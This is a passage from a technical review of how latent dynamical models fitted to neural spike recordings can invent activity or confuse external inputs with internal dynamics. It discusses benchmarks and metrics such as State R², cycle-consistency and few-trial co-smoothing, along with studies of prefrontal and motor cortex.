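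Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, applied a similar idea to a real wiring diagram. They argue that the approach is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in every brain region studied so far. A sparse diagram helps because it rules out most of the connections that a student model might otherwise include.

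Researchers without a full wiring diagram can still add some biological constraints to their models. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* gives a recurrent network separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, structured connections between them, and spiking dynamics. Some of these constraints improved the network's predictions of how simulated circuits and mouse brains respond to perturbation.

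How much a wiring diagram would help with the two integrators depends on how the chain is built. If each neuron excites only the next, the diagram contains no loops, so all the eigenvalues remain 0 whatever gains the student assigns to the neurons, and a false attractor is impossible. But if every pattern in the chain involves the whole population, the diagram is full of loops, and only the exact strengths of the connections prevent a self-sustaining pattern. The student would then need accurate weights, as well as a table of which neurons connect, to rule out an attractor.

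## Latent activity that the model invents

Missing neurons produce false attractors because the recording lacks information the model needs. Even when a recording contains enough information, a model can add latent activity that has no counterpart in the true system. In the benchmark paper, Versteeg and colleagues call these additions invented features and describe them as the opposite of underfitting, where a model lacks features that the system has. Underfitting leads to poor predictions, but invented features can leave the predicted firing rates unchanged or even make them more accurate.

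### Directions that the readout hides

Suppose a model has two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, and every neuron's firing rate depends only on their sum. The states (3, 0) and (1, 2) then give identical rates for the whole population, so the latent state can move between them without affecting the predictions. This readout is not injective, or one-to-one, because different latent states can give the same rates. Here, the rates stay the same whenever z₁ rises and z₂ falls by the same amount.

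Activity in a hidden direction does not worsen the fit when it occurs, but the flow field acts on the whole latent state, so hidden activity can change visible activity later. For example, a model may be fitted to spikes from the one-bit task without access to the input pulses. Its encoder processes the whole trial before the generator starts to run, so training can turn a hidden variable into a timer. The encoder sets this timer at the start of the trial, and the timer pushes the visible state over the boundary at the time of the flip in the spike data. The timer makes the predictions more accurate, even on held-out trials, because the encoder processes those in the same way. The real system has no such timer, and an outside pulse flips the bit.

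The benchmark paper uses a hypothetical model of the same task to show how invented activity can mislead. One latent dimension matches the true activity perfectly. A second, hidden dimension changes during the trial, so after the bit turns on and off again, the state settles at a different point from where it started. A researcher searching the model for fixed points would find one more than the real system has, and might conclude that the circuit stores a record of having been switched on.

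### Recurrent networks with room to spare

In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022), Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath measured how much latent activity fitted models invent. They simulated ten neurons driven by the Arneodo system, which is mildly chaotic and has three variables:

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = v, dv/dt = 5.5x − 4.5y − v − x³

The simulated system has three fixed points, at x = 0 and x ≈ ±2.35, and its paths pass close enough to them for a model to learn the flow there. The researchers divided the simulated spikes into 1,600 segments of 70 time steps and kept 320 for validation. They then trained two kinds of autoencoder, one with a gated recurrent network as its generator and the other with a neural differential equation.

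To grade the latent activity, they introduced a score called State R². The analyst finds the linear map, plus a constant shift, that best predicts the model's latent state ẑ from the true state z. The score is the share of the model's latent variance that this map explains:

State R² = Σᵢ Var(ẑᵢ) · R²(ẑᵢ, [Az + d]ᵢ) / Σᵢ Var(ẑᵢ)

State R² measures how well the true state predicts the model's state, so it falls when the model contains activity that the true state can't account for. Predicting the true state from the model's state would show whether the model captures it, but a model could pass that test with any amount of extra activity.

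The recurrent network needed ten latent dimensions to reconstruct the data as well as a three-dimensional neural differential equation did. Its State R² stayed fairly flat as its size increased, peaking at 0.69 with 50 dimensions. Even at that peak, almost a third of its latent variance had no linear counterpart in the true system. The three-dimensional neural differential equation scored 0.94, and scores gradually declined for larger versions.

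The extra activity also changed the fixed points. The large recurrent networks had the right number of fixed points, but each had many additional attracting directions. The encoder could therefore start a trial far from the states that the true system visits, and the generator would bring the state back over the first few time steps. In a real recording, this artifact could look like a population settling at the start of each trial. The larger neural differential equations tended to add damped oscillations.

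Two differences between the architectures accounted for most of the gap. The neural differential equation computes a change and adds it to the previous state, and the network that computes the change can be any size. Removing either property made the fit much worse.

Someone modeling a real recording doesn't know the right number of dimensions and has to choose it by the fit. This would have worked for the Arneodo and Rössler systems, which both have three variables, because the likelihood leveled off at three dimensions. But for the Lorenz system, models with five or ten dimensions fit substantially better than models with three. The researchers suspect that chaos is responsible. Nearby paths separate much faster in the Lorenz system than in the other two, so a small error in the starting state soon ruins the prediction, and extra dimensions may let the model correct the error along the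 way.

State R² also has two weaknesses. A model with one latent variable that copies one of the three true variables would score a perfect 1 while missing the other two, so the score means little without a good reconstruction. The score also drops when a latent variable is a nonlinear transformation of a true variable, even if the model has invented no activity. If a true variable z is spread evenly between −1 and +1 and the model's latent variable is eᶻ, the score is 0.94, although eᶻ contains no information beyond z.

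### Forcing the readout to be one-to-one

A readout that gives different firing rates for different latent states would remove the advantage of inventing activity that doesn't affect the rates. In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) built ODIN, a model with a readout designed to do this. ODIN pads the latent state with zeros until it has one entry per neuron, then changes it in 20 small steps, each computed by the same network. If the steps are small enough, subtracting them in reverse order recovers the latent state, so no two states can give the same rates. The method doesn't guarantee this, but in practice the recovered states matched the originals with an R² of at least 0.988.

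The researchers used the Arneodo system again, this time with 12 neurons. Each neuron had its own S-shaped response to the latent state, ranging from nearly linear to nearly a step. They fitted 75 models, with three kinds of readout, five sizes of latent space and five random starts for each combination. All the models used a neural differential equation for the flow. With three latent dimensions, the mean State R² was 0.70 for a linear readout, 0.89 for an ordinary neural network and 0.93 for ODIN. As the latent space grew, the ordinary network's score fell rapidly, while ODIN's stayed high.

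A separate test showed how training can lead a linear readout to hide latent activity. The simulated neurons had log rates that were linear in the latent state, so a linear readout was the correct form. The models still reconstructed the activity best with more than three dimensions. In models with ten dimensions, however, the readout's effective rank, roughly the number of latent dimensions that affect the predicted rates, averaged 3.74, so about six of the ten had no effect. There were enough neurons for the readout to show all ten, so the low rank was a result of training.

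A different kind of one-to-one readout produced a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that ODIN does well for some reason unrelated to injectivity. Stronger penalties on large weights, a common way to discourage needless complexity, tended to make the ordinary network's latent states worse.

The linear readout's score of 0.70 at three dimensions probably has a different cause, since a model of that size has no spare dimensions to hide. A linear readout followed by an exponential can't reproduce a rate that levels off, so the latent path has to bend to compensate. At the middle fixed point of the Arneodo system, the state spirals inward in two directions and moves away in a third. The linear model placed this point roughly correctly but missed the rotation. This false structure was visible in the predicted rates, and forcing the readout to be one-to-one would not have removed it.

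On the monkey maze recordings, ODIN with ten latent dimensions had a co-smoothing score of 0.333, compared with 0.287 for a linear readout with 25 dimensions and 0.237 for AutoLFADS restricted to ten. AutoLFADS with 100 dimensions scored higher than ODIN. The true latent activity in these recordings is unknown, so the main argument for ODIN is that it needs fewer dimensions to fit well. The model with an ordinary network as its readout, which had produced false latent activity in the simulations, performed about as well as ODIN on the recordings.

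### Model size and cycle-consistency

In the benchmark paper, Versteeg and colleagues fitted neural differential equations with linear readouts to the three-bit flip-flop, using 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 or 64 latent dimensions and five random starts for each size. All 30 models received the true inputs, so none needed a timer to replace a missing pulse. The smallest models underfit. Larger ones reconstructed the firing rates well, but their State R² fell steadily as the number of dimensions rose. The invented activity was easy to overlook because it could occur in dimensions that accounted for little of the latent activity. The true states predicted the eighth-largest pattern of latent activity much less well in a 64-dimensional model than in an 8-dimensional one.

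State R² requires the true states, so the researchers also proposed a score for real recordings, cycle-consistency. It measures how well the model's latent state can be recovered from the model's own predicted rates. The analyst fits a linear map from the latent state to the predicted log rates, discards directions that contribute less than 1% of the variance, and runs the map backwards to obtain a regenerated state z̃. The score is

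1 − Σᵢ wᵢ(ẑᵢ − z̃ᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ(ẑᵢ − z̄ᵢ)²

where z̄ᵢ is the mean of latent variable i, the weights wᵢ are proportional to each variable's variance, and the sums also run over time. Hidden activity can't be regenerated, so it lowers the score. Across the 30 models, cycle-consistency and State R² had a strong linear relationship.

Cycle-consistency can understate invisible activity because it weights each latent variable's error by that variable's variance. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated latent variables, one visible with variance 3 and one invisible with variance 1. Running the map backwards recovers the visible variable perfectly and replaces the invisible one with its mean. The weighted error is 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the weighted total is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, so cycle-consistency is 0.9. A quarter of the latent variance is invisible, but the score falls by only a tenth because variance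 counts in both the weight and the error. If the invisible variable also has no counterpart in the true system, State R² for the same model is 0.75.

Rescaling the invisible variable can raise the score further. If you divide the variable by 10 and increase its influence in the flow field to compensate, the model behaves exactly as before, but the variable's variance falls to 0.01 and cycle-consistency rises to 0.99999. A score near 1 therefore doesn't rule out a small hidden variable that controls when the visible ones change, and such a variable could matter a great deal to a claim about mechanism.

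The harm done by extra latent dimensions depends on the fitting method as well as on how many there are. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) reports that, with its own method, a few extra latent variables produced redundant versions of the true dynamics instead of a different model. The comparison method, which combines an autoencoder with SINDy, gave qualitatively different equations from one random start to the next.

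### Extra states at no cost

Dabholkar and Barak studied invented latent activity in hidden Markov models, a simpler kind of model in which we can see every state and transition. At each time step, the system is in one of a few discrete states. It moves to the next state with fixed probabilities, and in each state, every neuron has a certain probability of firing.

Their teacher had four states, which it visited in a cycle with occasional random jumps. A student could have two copies of each state, with the same firing probabilities in both copies. It starts every trial in the first set of four and switches sets each time it completes the cycle, so it takes eight steps to return to the same state. If its jump probabilities match the teacher's, it assigns every possible recording the same probability as the teacher does. No prediction score can then distinguish the two models, however much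 data there is. But a researcher reading the student's transitions would report a rhythm half as fast as the real one, or a third as fast if there were three copies. The extra dynamics can be nearly anything, as long as all copies of a state have the same firing probabilities and the same total chance of moving to the copies of any given state.

Training does produce students of this general type. Dabholkar and Barak fitted 400 students with between 4 and 15 states, and all of them had high co-smoothing scores. The teacher's states were easy to decode from the students' states, and easier still for students with better scores. The errors in decoding the students' states from the teacher's varied widely and were only weakly related to the score. One good student had ten states but rarely used the extra ones. A bad student with eight states contained the right cycle, but also had a branch leading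 into it and detours out of it. The firing probabilities along these extra paths agreed with those of the true states, so co-smoothing did not detect them.

One proposed remedy is few-trial co-smoothing. The evaluator freezes the trained model and uses only k trials to fit a new readout for a group of neurons that the model has never predicted. The score is how well this readout predicts the same neurons on test trials, averaged over several random choices of the k trials.

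A small example shows why this penalizes extra states. Suppose a neuron fires with the same probability in each of two time steps, and the readout is fitted to k trials. One student uses one state for both steps, so its readout estimates the probability from all 2k observations. Another student uses a separate state for each step, so its readout estimates the probability twice, from k observations each time. Dabholkar and Barak calculate that the expected loss in log-likelihood is about 1/(2k) for the first student and 1/k for the second. With 6 trials, the losses are 0.083 and 0.167. With 600 trials, both are below 0.002, so an evaluator who fits the readout to a large dataset would hardly notice the difference.

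Among the students whose ordinary co-smoothing was within 0.001 of the teacher's, the six-trial score was strongly related to how much extra activity they contained. Real recordings have no teacher, so the researchers used other models instead. If every well-fitting model contains the true latent activity plus extra activity of its own, the model with the least extra activity should be the easiest to decode from the others. On the monkey maze data, models that were easier to decode had better few-trial scores, both for LFADS and for a transformer. Ordinary co-smoothing didn't show this relationship. Two LFADS models had nearly identical co-smoothing scores, 0.3647 and 0.3643, but differed in how easily they could be decoded from the others.

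This evidence comes from one set of recordings, for which the researchers chose k = 128 because it separated the models they had. If k is too small, the score is mostly noise, and if it is too large, the penalty disappears. The comparison between models also counts invented activity as real if all the models share it. Models of the same type, trained in the same way, could well share some.

### Features that recur in both halves of the data

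A model can invent latent activity even without hidden directions. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, found this in a model with a single latent variable x. The variable drifts downhill on a landscape, or potential, Φ(x), while noise pushes it around, so each valley is an attractor. Their fitting method lets Φ take any continuous shape and improves it in small steps, producing a long series of candidate landscapes.

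In tests on simulated spikes, the series passed close to the true landscape and then developed extra features, such as valleys that the true system lacked. These came from chance patterns in the training spikes. When the researchers supplied fresh spikes at every step, the method reliably recovered the true landscape. With a fixed dataset, the likelihood of the validation data rose quickly and then stayed almost level, so landscapes with different numbers of attractors predicted new spikes about equally well. Because the validation data are also noisy, chance could determine which landscape scored best. The best-scoring landscape was close to the truth on some simulated datasets and had false valleys on others.

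Here the firing rate depended directly on x, so the false structure affected the rates, but the effect was too small to detect with a realistic amount of validation data. Cycle-consistency would not have revealed it either.

Genkin and Engel's alternative uses the fact that true features should be the same in any sample, while chance patterns differ. They split the data into halves and fit a series of landscapes to each half. The same feature can appear earlier in one series than in the other, so they compare landscapes of equal complexity, measured by how much structure each landscape imposes on the latent paths. The landscapes from the two halves agree at low complexity but diverge past a certain point. Genkin and Engel keep the most complex landscape on which the halves still agree.

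They applied this to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where neurons alternate between vigorous and faint firing. The landscapes with the best validation scores differed between halves of the data. The landscapes chosen for agreement between the halves had two valleys, which suggests that the activity switches between two fairly stable states rather than fluctuating around one.

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, extended this kind of model to decisions. Two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green and touched a target to answer. The latent variable starts each trial near some initial value and ends it at one of two boundaries, one for each choice:

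dx/dt = −D · dΦ/dx + √(2D) · ξ(t)

where ξ is random noise and D sets its strength. Each neuron has its own curve relating x to its firing rate, and the curve can have any shape. This freedom addresses the problem seen with ODIN's linear competitor. If a model requires every neuron's rate to rise or fall steadily with the latent state, it may need extra latent dimensions to explain neurons that don't. The constant noise strength also prevents the curves from bending the axis of x, because a bent axis would make the noise stronger in some places than in others.

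The researchers first fitted each neuron separately and obtained usable fits for 184. The landscapes shared a shape, with a slope down to the correct choice and a single barrier in front of the wrong one. For easy checkerboards, the slope was steeper and the barrier higher. The neurons' average firing rates differed greatly, but in the model these differences came from the neurons' response curves. Landscapes from different neurons had average correlations of 0.86 in one monkey and 0.88 in the other. The fits explained a median of only 28% and 20% of the variation in spike times, but most of the rest was consistent with the randomness of spiking.

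Agreement among 184 separate fits makes it unlikely that the barrier is a chance pattern in a few neurons' spikes. It is weaker evidence against errors shared by all the fits, since each assumed one latent variable and two boundaries. The researchers also checked their method on a recording where optogenetic perturbations, which use light to alter neural activity, had established the true dynamics.

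In general, comparing samples removes only errors that differ between samples. Michalowski cautions that the approach may not suit every situation in *How to figure out what you don't know*, an article from the institute where Genkin and Engel did the work. The approach can discard a real feature that appears on too few trials to show up in both halves. It also needs a measure of complexity, and researchers have not agreed on one for large neural networks.

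### When the hidden variable is real

All of these methods favor models with little activity beyond what the recorded neurons show, so they can favor the wrong model if the real mechanism includes a variable that those neurons don't show.

The two-neuron chain from the discussion of missing neurons is a simple case. When the experimenter records only the second neuron, the fitted unit excites itself, although the real circuit has no loops. This false model has a single latent variable that is fully visible in the recorded activity, so its cycle-consistency is a perfect 1. A model whose latent activity matched the two real neurons exactly would score 0.73, because the recorded activity doesn't reveal the first neuron directly. Requiring a one-to-one readout would rule out the correct model.

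The other checks also fail to expose the error, which is in the false model's rule for how latent activity changes. The model's only latent variable is the activity of the second neuron, which is part of the true state and not invented, so State R² is also 1. A readout for the recorded neuron needs one weight in the false model and two in the correct one, so a score based on few trials would tend to favor the false model. Fitting each half of a long recording separately would give the same self-excitation, because the same neuron is missing from both halves.

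## Unmeasured inputs confused with internal dynamics

In the two-neuron chain, the fitted model represents input from the hidden neuron as self-excitation. A signal from another brain area would have the same effect on the recorded neuron. Recording every neuron in an area would solve only part of the problem, because cortical areas constantly receive outside signals that experimenters rarely measure.

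A fitted model can wrongly attribute input-driven activity to the area's own dynamics, or attribute activity that the area sustains by itself to the inputs. Versteeg and colleagues call this dynamical misattribution.

### An input for every flow field

Suppose an experimenter knows the latent path z(t) exactly. Take any flow field f̂ and define an input

û(t) = dz/dt − f̂(z(t))

Then dz/dt = f̂(z) + û at every moment, so f̂ and û together reproduce the path exactly. This is true even with perfect recordings, so better recordings can't help.

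The simplest case is activity that stays at 1. Three flow fields can explain it, each with a different constant input:

| Flow field | Input that holds activity at 1 | Activity one time unit after the input stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect memory) | 0 | 1 |
| −z (leak) | 1 | 0.37 |
| z (self-excitation) | −1 | 2.72 |

All three fit equally well as long as the activity stays at 1, and they differ only when the input stops. If the recording comes from an area that might hold a memory, choosing between the first two rows means deciding whether the area stores the memory or receives it from another area that does.

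The same thing can happen in the one-bit flip-flop. If a model's flow field is the leak, it needs the input û = dz/dt + z. Between pulses z stays near +1 or −1, so û does too. The inferred input is then a copy of the stored bit, although the real input between pulses is zero.

The obvious remedy is to limit the input. The journal paper on LFADS, *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders* (Pandarinath, O'Shea and colleagues, 2018), requires the input to be considerably less dynamically complex than the state. It states that without such a condition, the equation for the dynamics does not constrain the data. One way to impose this condition is to allow fewer input channels than latent variables.

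This does rule out some flow fields, but it can leave the most interesting part open. Take the damped Duffing oscillator from earlier and allow an inferred input only in its second equation. The true equation is dz₂/dt = z₁ − z₁³ − 0.3z₂. A model could instead use

dz₂/dt = −z₁ − 0.3z₂ + û, with û = 2z₁ − z₁³

The two systems follow identical paths. But without its one input channel, the new system has a single stable fixed point at the origin and therefore no memory, whereas the true one has two stable fixed points and a saddle.

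Making the input simpler in time doesn't distinguish it from internal dynamics either. *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* adds a learned bias to LFADS for each trial. This input is constant within a trial, but a constant input is enough to make the leaky unit look like a memory.

### The controller and the generator

In LFADS, the generator supplies the internal dynamics, and the controller network infers the inputs. At each time step, the controller receives an encoding of the spikes from the whole trial, including later ones, along with the generator's factors from the previous step. It outputs the mean and spread of a distribution over inputs, and the generator receives a sample from that distribution.

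The controller should infer inputs only when the generator can't account for the data alone, but the architecture doesn't enforce this. The split between inputs and internal dynamics depends on the penalty for inferred inputs that deviate from their default distribution. In the original version, the default is a Gaussian with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation s. If the inferred distribution has mean μ and the same standard deviation, the penalty at one time step is μ²/(2s²).

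An input one standard deviation from zero therefore adds 0.5 to the penalty at each step. A pulse that lasts five steps adds 2.5, while holding a bit in place for 100 steps adds 50. Training balances this penalty against the log-likelihood of the spikes, so a strong penalty favors brief pulses, with the generator storing the bit. If the penalty is weak, the controller can hold the bit itself with little effect on the training objective. Shrinking the input and enlarging the generator's response to it doesn't avoid the penalty, because this also amplifies the random part of the sample, and narrowing the distribution to reduce that randomness is penalized too.

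Sussillo and colleagues added a second, opposing penalty on large weights in the generator, which discourages complicated internal dynamics and makes the model rely more on inputs. They say that separating dynamics from inputs is ill-posed in general, and suggest setting the balance according to the kind of experiment, since internal dynamics are probably more important in motor tasks and inputs in tasks with a lot of sensory stimulation. That is a sensible starting point, but a researcher who wants to find out how much of the activity is internal would be putting part of the answer into the model.

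Their own test used simulated chaotic networks of 50 units. In each one-second trial, the network received one strong pulse at a random time in the middle half of the trial, and LFADS had a single inferred input. On most trials the inferred input peaked close to the true pulse. But in the more chaotic network, LFADS also used the input to shape the activity when there was no pulse.

The researchers then fitted networks that received no pulses. The inferred input was still about as strong as it had been away from the pulses in the driven networks. Real pulses stood out from this background, at least on average, but a nonzero inferred input is not by itself evidence that the system received any input.

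### Right path, wrong fixed points

Finding the time of a pulse is easier than finding the flow field. The benchmark by Versteeg and colleagues tests both on the three-bit flip-flop, where the inputs and the fixed points are known. Its score for inferred inputs is Input R². The analyst finds the linear map, plus a constant shift, that best predicts the true inputs u from the inferred inputs û:

Input R² = Σᵢ Var(uᵢ) · R²(uᵢ, [Cû + d]ᵢ) / Σᵢ Var(uᵢ)

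Input R² is computed by predicting the true inputs from the inferred ones, so a score of 1 means that the inferred inputs contain everything in the true ones. It doesn't penalize extra inferred inputs. A model with three correct inputs and a fourth that has no counterpart in the true system would still score 1. State R² is computed in the opposite direction, by predicting the model's latent state from the true state.

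A model can also score low because it leaves out inputs that have little effect. On the flip-flop task, a positive pulse has little effect if the bit is already positive. If pulse signs are random, about half the pulses are redundant. A model that inferred every bit-flipping pulse correctly and ignored the rest would score only about 0.5 against the full set of pulses. Versteeg and colleagues therefore compared the inferred inputs with both the true inputs and the "effective" inputs, those that should flip a bit.

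They fitted LFADS models with different weights on the input penalty. The default distribution this time was a Student's t, which allows occasional large values and so suits inputs that are mostly near zero. Many models scored high on co-smoothing and cycle-consistency but had extremely poor Input R². Input R² rose with the penalty until the penalty became so strong that the models underfit.

Among the models described earlier that matched the latent activity, only those with high Input R² also had the right fixed points. In some of the models with low Input R², the inferred inputs resembled the state of the network, much as the leaky unit's input copies the stored bit. Researchers can check for this resemblance without knowing the true system. It is a warning sign but not conclusive, because a brain area could really be receiving a copy of a memory from somewhere else.

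Researchers can't compute Input R² for most real recordings because it requires the true inputs. The benchmark uses co-smoothing and cycle-consistency as substitutes for its other two scores but has no substitute for Input R², which Versteeg and colleagues consider a major focus for future work. Automatic tuning that chooses penalties by held-out performance is unlikely to solve this problem, since models with very different inputs can perform about equally well.

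The experiment suggests a rule of thumb of using the strongest penalty that doesn't make the fit worse. That would have worked here because the task-trained network stores the bits itself and receives only brief pulses. For a brain area that mostly follows its inputs, the same rule could lead the model to infer internal dynamics that don't exist.

### Two explanations of the same prefrontal recordings

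The ambiguity also affects a well-known question about real recordings. Two monkeys watched moving colored dots and had to report either their overall direction or their main color, depending on a cue. The irrelevant feature was always present and often indicated the wrong answer. The question is how the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in flexible decisions, let the relevant evidence affect the choice and discarded the rest.

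Earlier work had favored an explanation based on internal dynamics. Activity related to motion and color looked much the same in both contexts, so the inputs did not seem to change. Artificial networks trained on the task with fixed inputs could solve it by changing how their recurrent dynamics processed those inputs.

A one-variable example shows why a change in the input is hard to exclude. Suppose a latent variable keeps 90% of its value at each step and receives an input of 1. It settles at 10. It would settle at 5 in the other context if the input were halved or if the 90% were reduced to 80%. The variable approaches 5 at a different speed in each case, so here the time course would distinguish them. The two explanations are harder to distinguish when there are many latent variables and the model also has to infer the input.

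*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models to the original recordings of 727 units in one monkey and 574 in the other. In each model the latent state evolved as z(t) = Az(t−1) + Bu(t), with the inputs u inferred from the data. One class of models allowed the dynamics A to change with context and kept the inputs the same, while the other kept A the same and allowed B to change, which altered the strength and direction of the inputs.

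Both classes fit stimulus combinations left out of training about equally well. Allowing both A and B to change did not improve the fit, whereas allowing neither to change made it substantially worse. The recordings therefore supported the claim that something beyond the starting state changes with context, but they did not identify what changes.

The fits explained only 27% of the variance, but much of the rest is probably noise rather than a failure of the linear dynamics. The researchers hadn't smoothed the responses, and they had included weakly active neurons. A more flexible model, whose inputs could affect activity at any later time in any pattern, explained hardly any more.

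In the solution where the dynamics change between contexts, non-normal connectivity makes a relevant input persist for a while, and an irrelevant one decays quickly. In the solution where the inputs change, brief inputs start to decay immediately in both contexts, but the relevant ones are stronger. In this second solution, from 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared, the motion input was on average 38% weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and the color input was 22% weaker. The input directions also shifted somewhat. These changes are within the range of some attention effects that other researchers have measured in sensory areas, so the second solution is biologically plausible.

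In the changed-input model, input-related activity also looked largely stable across contexts, as it did in the recordings. This stability had earlier counted as evidence against the model, but that argument relied on how the paths looked, and changes of this size were too subtle to see there.

The inferred inputs depend on a penalty here too. When the penalty was very weak, different random starts gave inconsistent solutions. Over a thousandfold range of stronger penalties, the inferred inputs were similar. This is reassuring about each class of model separately, but it doesn't help us choose between the two classes.

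As a check, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted both classes to a task-trained network whose inputs were known not to change with context. Both again fit equally well, but the wrong class, in which the inputs change, needed a very large number of latent variables and extreme amplification. Neither class showed these warning signs when fitted to the prefrontal recordings. The researchers propose perturbing the neural activity directly. Strong amplification of the perturbation would favor changed dynamics, while steady decay would favor changed inputs. Both may also change with context, since the model that allowed this behaved like a mixture of the two classes.

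Other data on flexible decisions have the same limitation. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* acknowledges that its analyses of experimental data can't distinguish context-dependent recurrent dynamics from changed sensory inputs. It suggests that applying LFADS or a related method to large simultaneous recordings might help. Given the benchmark results, whether it does would depend heavily on how the method handles inputs.

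### Differences between repeated trials

Most of the prefrontal neurons in that study were not recorded at the same time, so the models had to use averages over trials. Simultaneous recordings also capture how the population's activity varies between repetitions of the same trial. *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (Galgali, Sahani and Mante, 2023) uses this variation to separate a population's own dynamics from its inputs.

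The idea is to subtract the average path z̄(t) for a condition from the path on each trial. What remains is the residual, r = z − z̄. If the input is the same on every repetition, it contributes equally to both paths and cancels. For small residuals,

dr/dt ≈ J(t)r + noise

where J is the Jacobian of the flow field at the average path. The equation has no input term, so the way residuals grow or shrink reveals the internal dynamics near that path.

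In the earlier example, where activity is held at 1, chance might move it to 1.1 on one trial. If the population is a perfect memory, the extra 0.1 stays. If it is a leaky unit with a constant input, the extra 0.1 falls to 0.037 after one time constant. The experimenter can therefore tell the two apart while the input is still on. Mante points out that a full description of residual dynamics also predicts how the population should respond to small, arbitrary perturbations.

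Galgali and colleagues applied the method to prefrontal recordings from monkeys that reported perceptual decisions with eye movements. The internal dynamics changed during a trial but were always stable, meaning that small deviations eventually died out. During the eye movements, the average activity rotated strongly. The residuals suggested that inputs from other areas drive this rotation. A model without inputs, fitted to the average activity, would have had to produce the rotation with its own flow field.

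All of this depends on the inputs being the same on every trial. Suppose the leaky unit receives an input of 1.1 on half the trials and 0.9 on the others, perhaps because the animal's attention varies. The activity settles at 1.1 or 0.9, so the residuals stay at +0.1 or −0.1 for as long as the input lasts, as they would in a perfect memory.

Spiking noise causes the opposite error, making patterns seem to decay faster than they do, so an analysis has to correct for it. If half the variance in the measured residuals is noise that is independent from one time step to the next, a plain regression will estimate that a pattern keeps 45% of its size at each step when the true figure is 90%. Unrecorded neurons can also distort the estimates. Qian and colleagues analyzed linear networks whose activity consisted entirely of noise-driven fluctuations, and fits to a few neurons still exaggerated the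 time constants.

A residual analysis also doesn't identify the inputs. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues suggest combining it with models like theirs, which estimate inputs from the average responses.

### Adding measured inputs and behavior

Experimenters do know some of the inputs, such as the stimuli they present or the electrical stimulation they apply. Leaving these out of a model can make it less accurate. In the simulated nerve cell discussed earlier, the equation-search method recovered the gate velocities much better when it had the experimenter's command as an input.

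*BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) includes measured inputs in a nonlinear model of neural activity and behavior. It trains recurrent networks to forecast activity as well as fit it, and prioritizes the internal dynamics related to the behavior of interest. Forecasting helps because the model can't use later activity to infer what input would have produced it, as the LFADS controller can. In simulations, the method accurately learned the target internal dynamics.

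A measured input has to vary to be informative. Suppose the stimulus s stays at 1 and affects the activity z with an unknown strength b, so that dz/dt = f(z) + bs. If the activity also stays at 1, we learn only that f(1) = −b. The system could be a memory with b = 0 or a leaky unit with b = 1. Turning the stimulus off would help, unless an unmeasured input changed at the same moment. This is plausible because a stimulus usually reaches several brain areas, which send signals to one another. Even in the primary visual cortex, as Sussillo and colleagues note, the signal that arrives has already been transformed several times.

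Behavior can also give clues about inputs, especially those that barely affect the recorded activity. In *BAND*, Kudryashova, Hurwitz and colleagues (2025) studied monkeys that reached for targets while a device pushed the hand sideways. The monkeys used touch and vision to correct their movements, so this sensory information must have reached the motor system as new input during the reach. The corrections appeared as oscillations in hand velocity at about four or five cycles per second.

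In one example session, predicting the average movement to each target explained 84% of the variance in hand velocity. Decoding velocity from a standard LFADS model explained 83%, and the decoded oscillations had the wrong timing. BAND, which has a similar structure but is trained to predict hand velocity as well as spikes, explained 92% and got the timing right. The two models reconstructed the neural activity almost equally well, with scores of 0.264 and 0.259, so it would be hard to tell from the spike-based score that one of them had missed the corrections.

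The researchers also made the starting state depend only on activity before the movement, and gave the controller only activity during it. This kept LFADS from relying too much on the controller, but it also built in an assumption about which activity belongs to the plan and which to later inputs. Predicting hand movement more accurately doesn't test that assumption, because nobody measured the signals that reached the motor cortex during the reach.

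## Low-dimensional fits to chaotic and high-dimensional networks

A fitted model may also infer a false input because it has too few latent variables. If the population's activity has more dimensions than the latent state, the model may represent the extra dimensions as an input or as noise. The modeler chooses the number of latent variables. The 2018 review *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* describes this choice in a linear dynamical system as a tradeoff between accuracy and the amount of data needed for fitting.

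### What a small model does with the rest

Suppose the true system has two variables, z and w, and the model includes only z. The true velocity of z depends on both variables, but the model's flow field can have only one velocity at each value of z. With a least-squares fit, that velocity is the average of the velocities that occurred at that value of z.

Averaging the velocity at each value of z can create false fixed points. If z moves back and forth between −1 and 1 at a constant speed of 1, and w is its direction of travel, then the velocity at every point between the two ends is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the average is zero. The one-variable fit therefore has a line of fixed points between −1 and 1, although the real activity never stops moving. Small models fitted to a few neurons also tend to produce false attractors, but this error can occur even when the recording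 contains every neuron.

The fit still has to account for the velocities of +1 and −1. In a model with process noise, they become random kicks, and in a model with an inferred input, they become a signal that switches back and forth. The noise explanation is easier to recognize as wrong. Most models assume that noise is independent across time steps, but these errors keep the same sign for two time units at a stretch, which a plot of the errors over time will show. An inferred input can follow any time course, so it leaves no such pattern in the errors.

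Two latent variables would be enough for this example, but not for chaos, in which activity stays bounded and never repeats. In a smooth two-dimensional flow without noise or input, paths can't cross. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded path must then approach a fixed point, a closed loop or a set of fixed points joined by paths. A two-variable differential equation fitted to chaotic activity will therefore contain fixed points or cycles regardless of the data. This limit doesn't apply to flows with three variables or to discrete-time models.

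Small models also tend to capture the largest signals, which may not be the ones that matter for the task. Suppose an animal's running produces a rhythm along two directions of neural activity, each with a variance of 10, while a stored bit moves the activity between −1 and +1 along a third, with a variance of 1. A two-variable model chosen to explain the most variance will capture the rhythm and miss the stored bit, but still explain 95% of the variance.

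### Measured dimension

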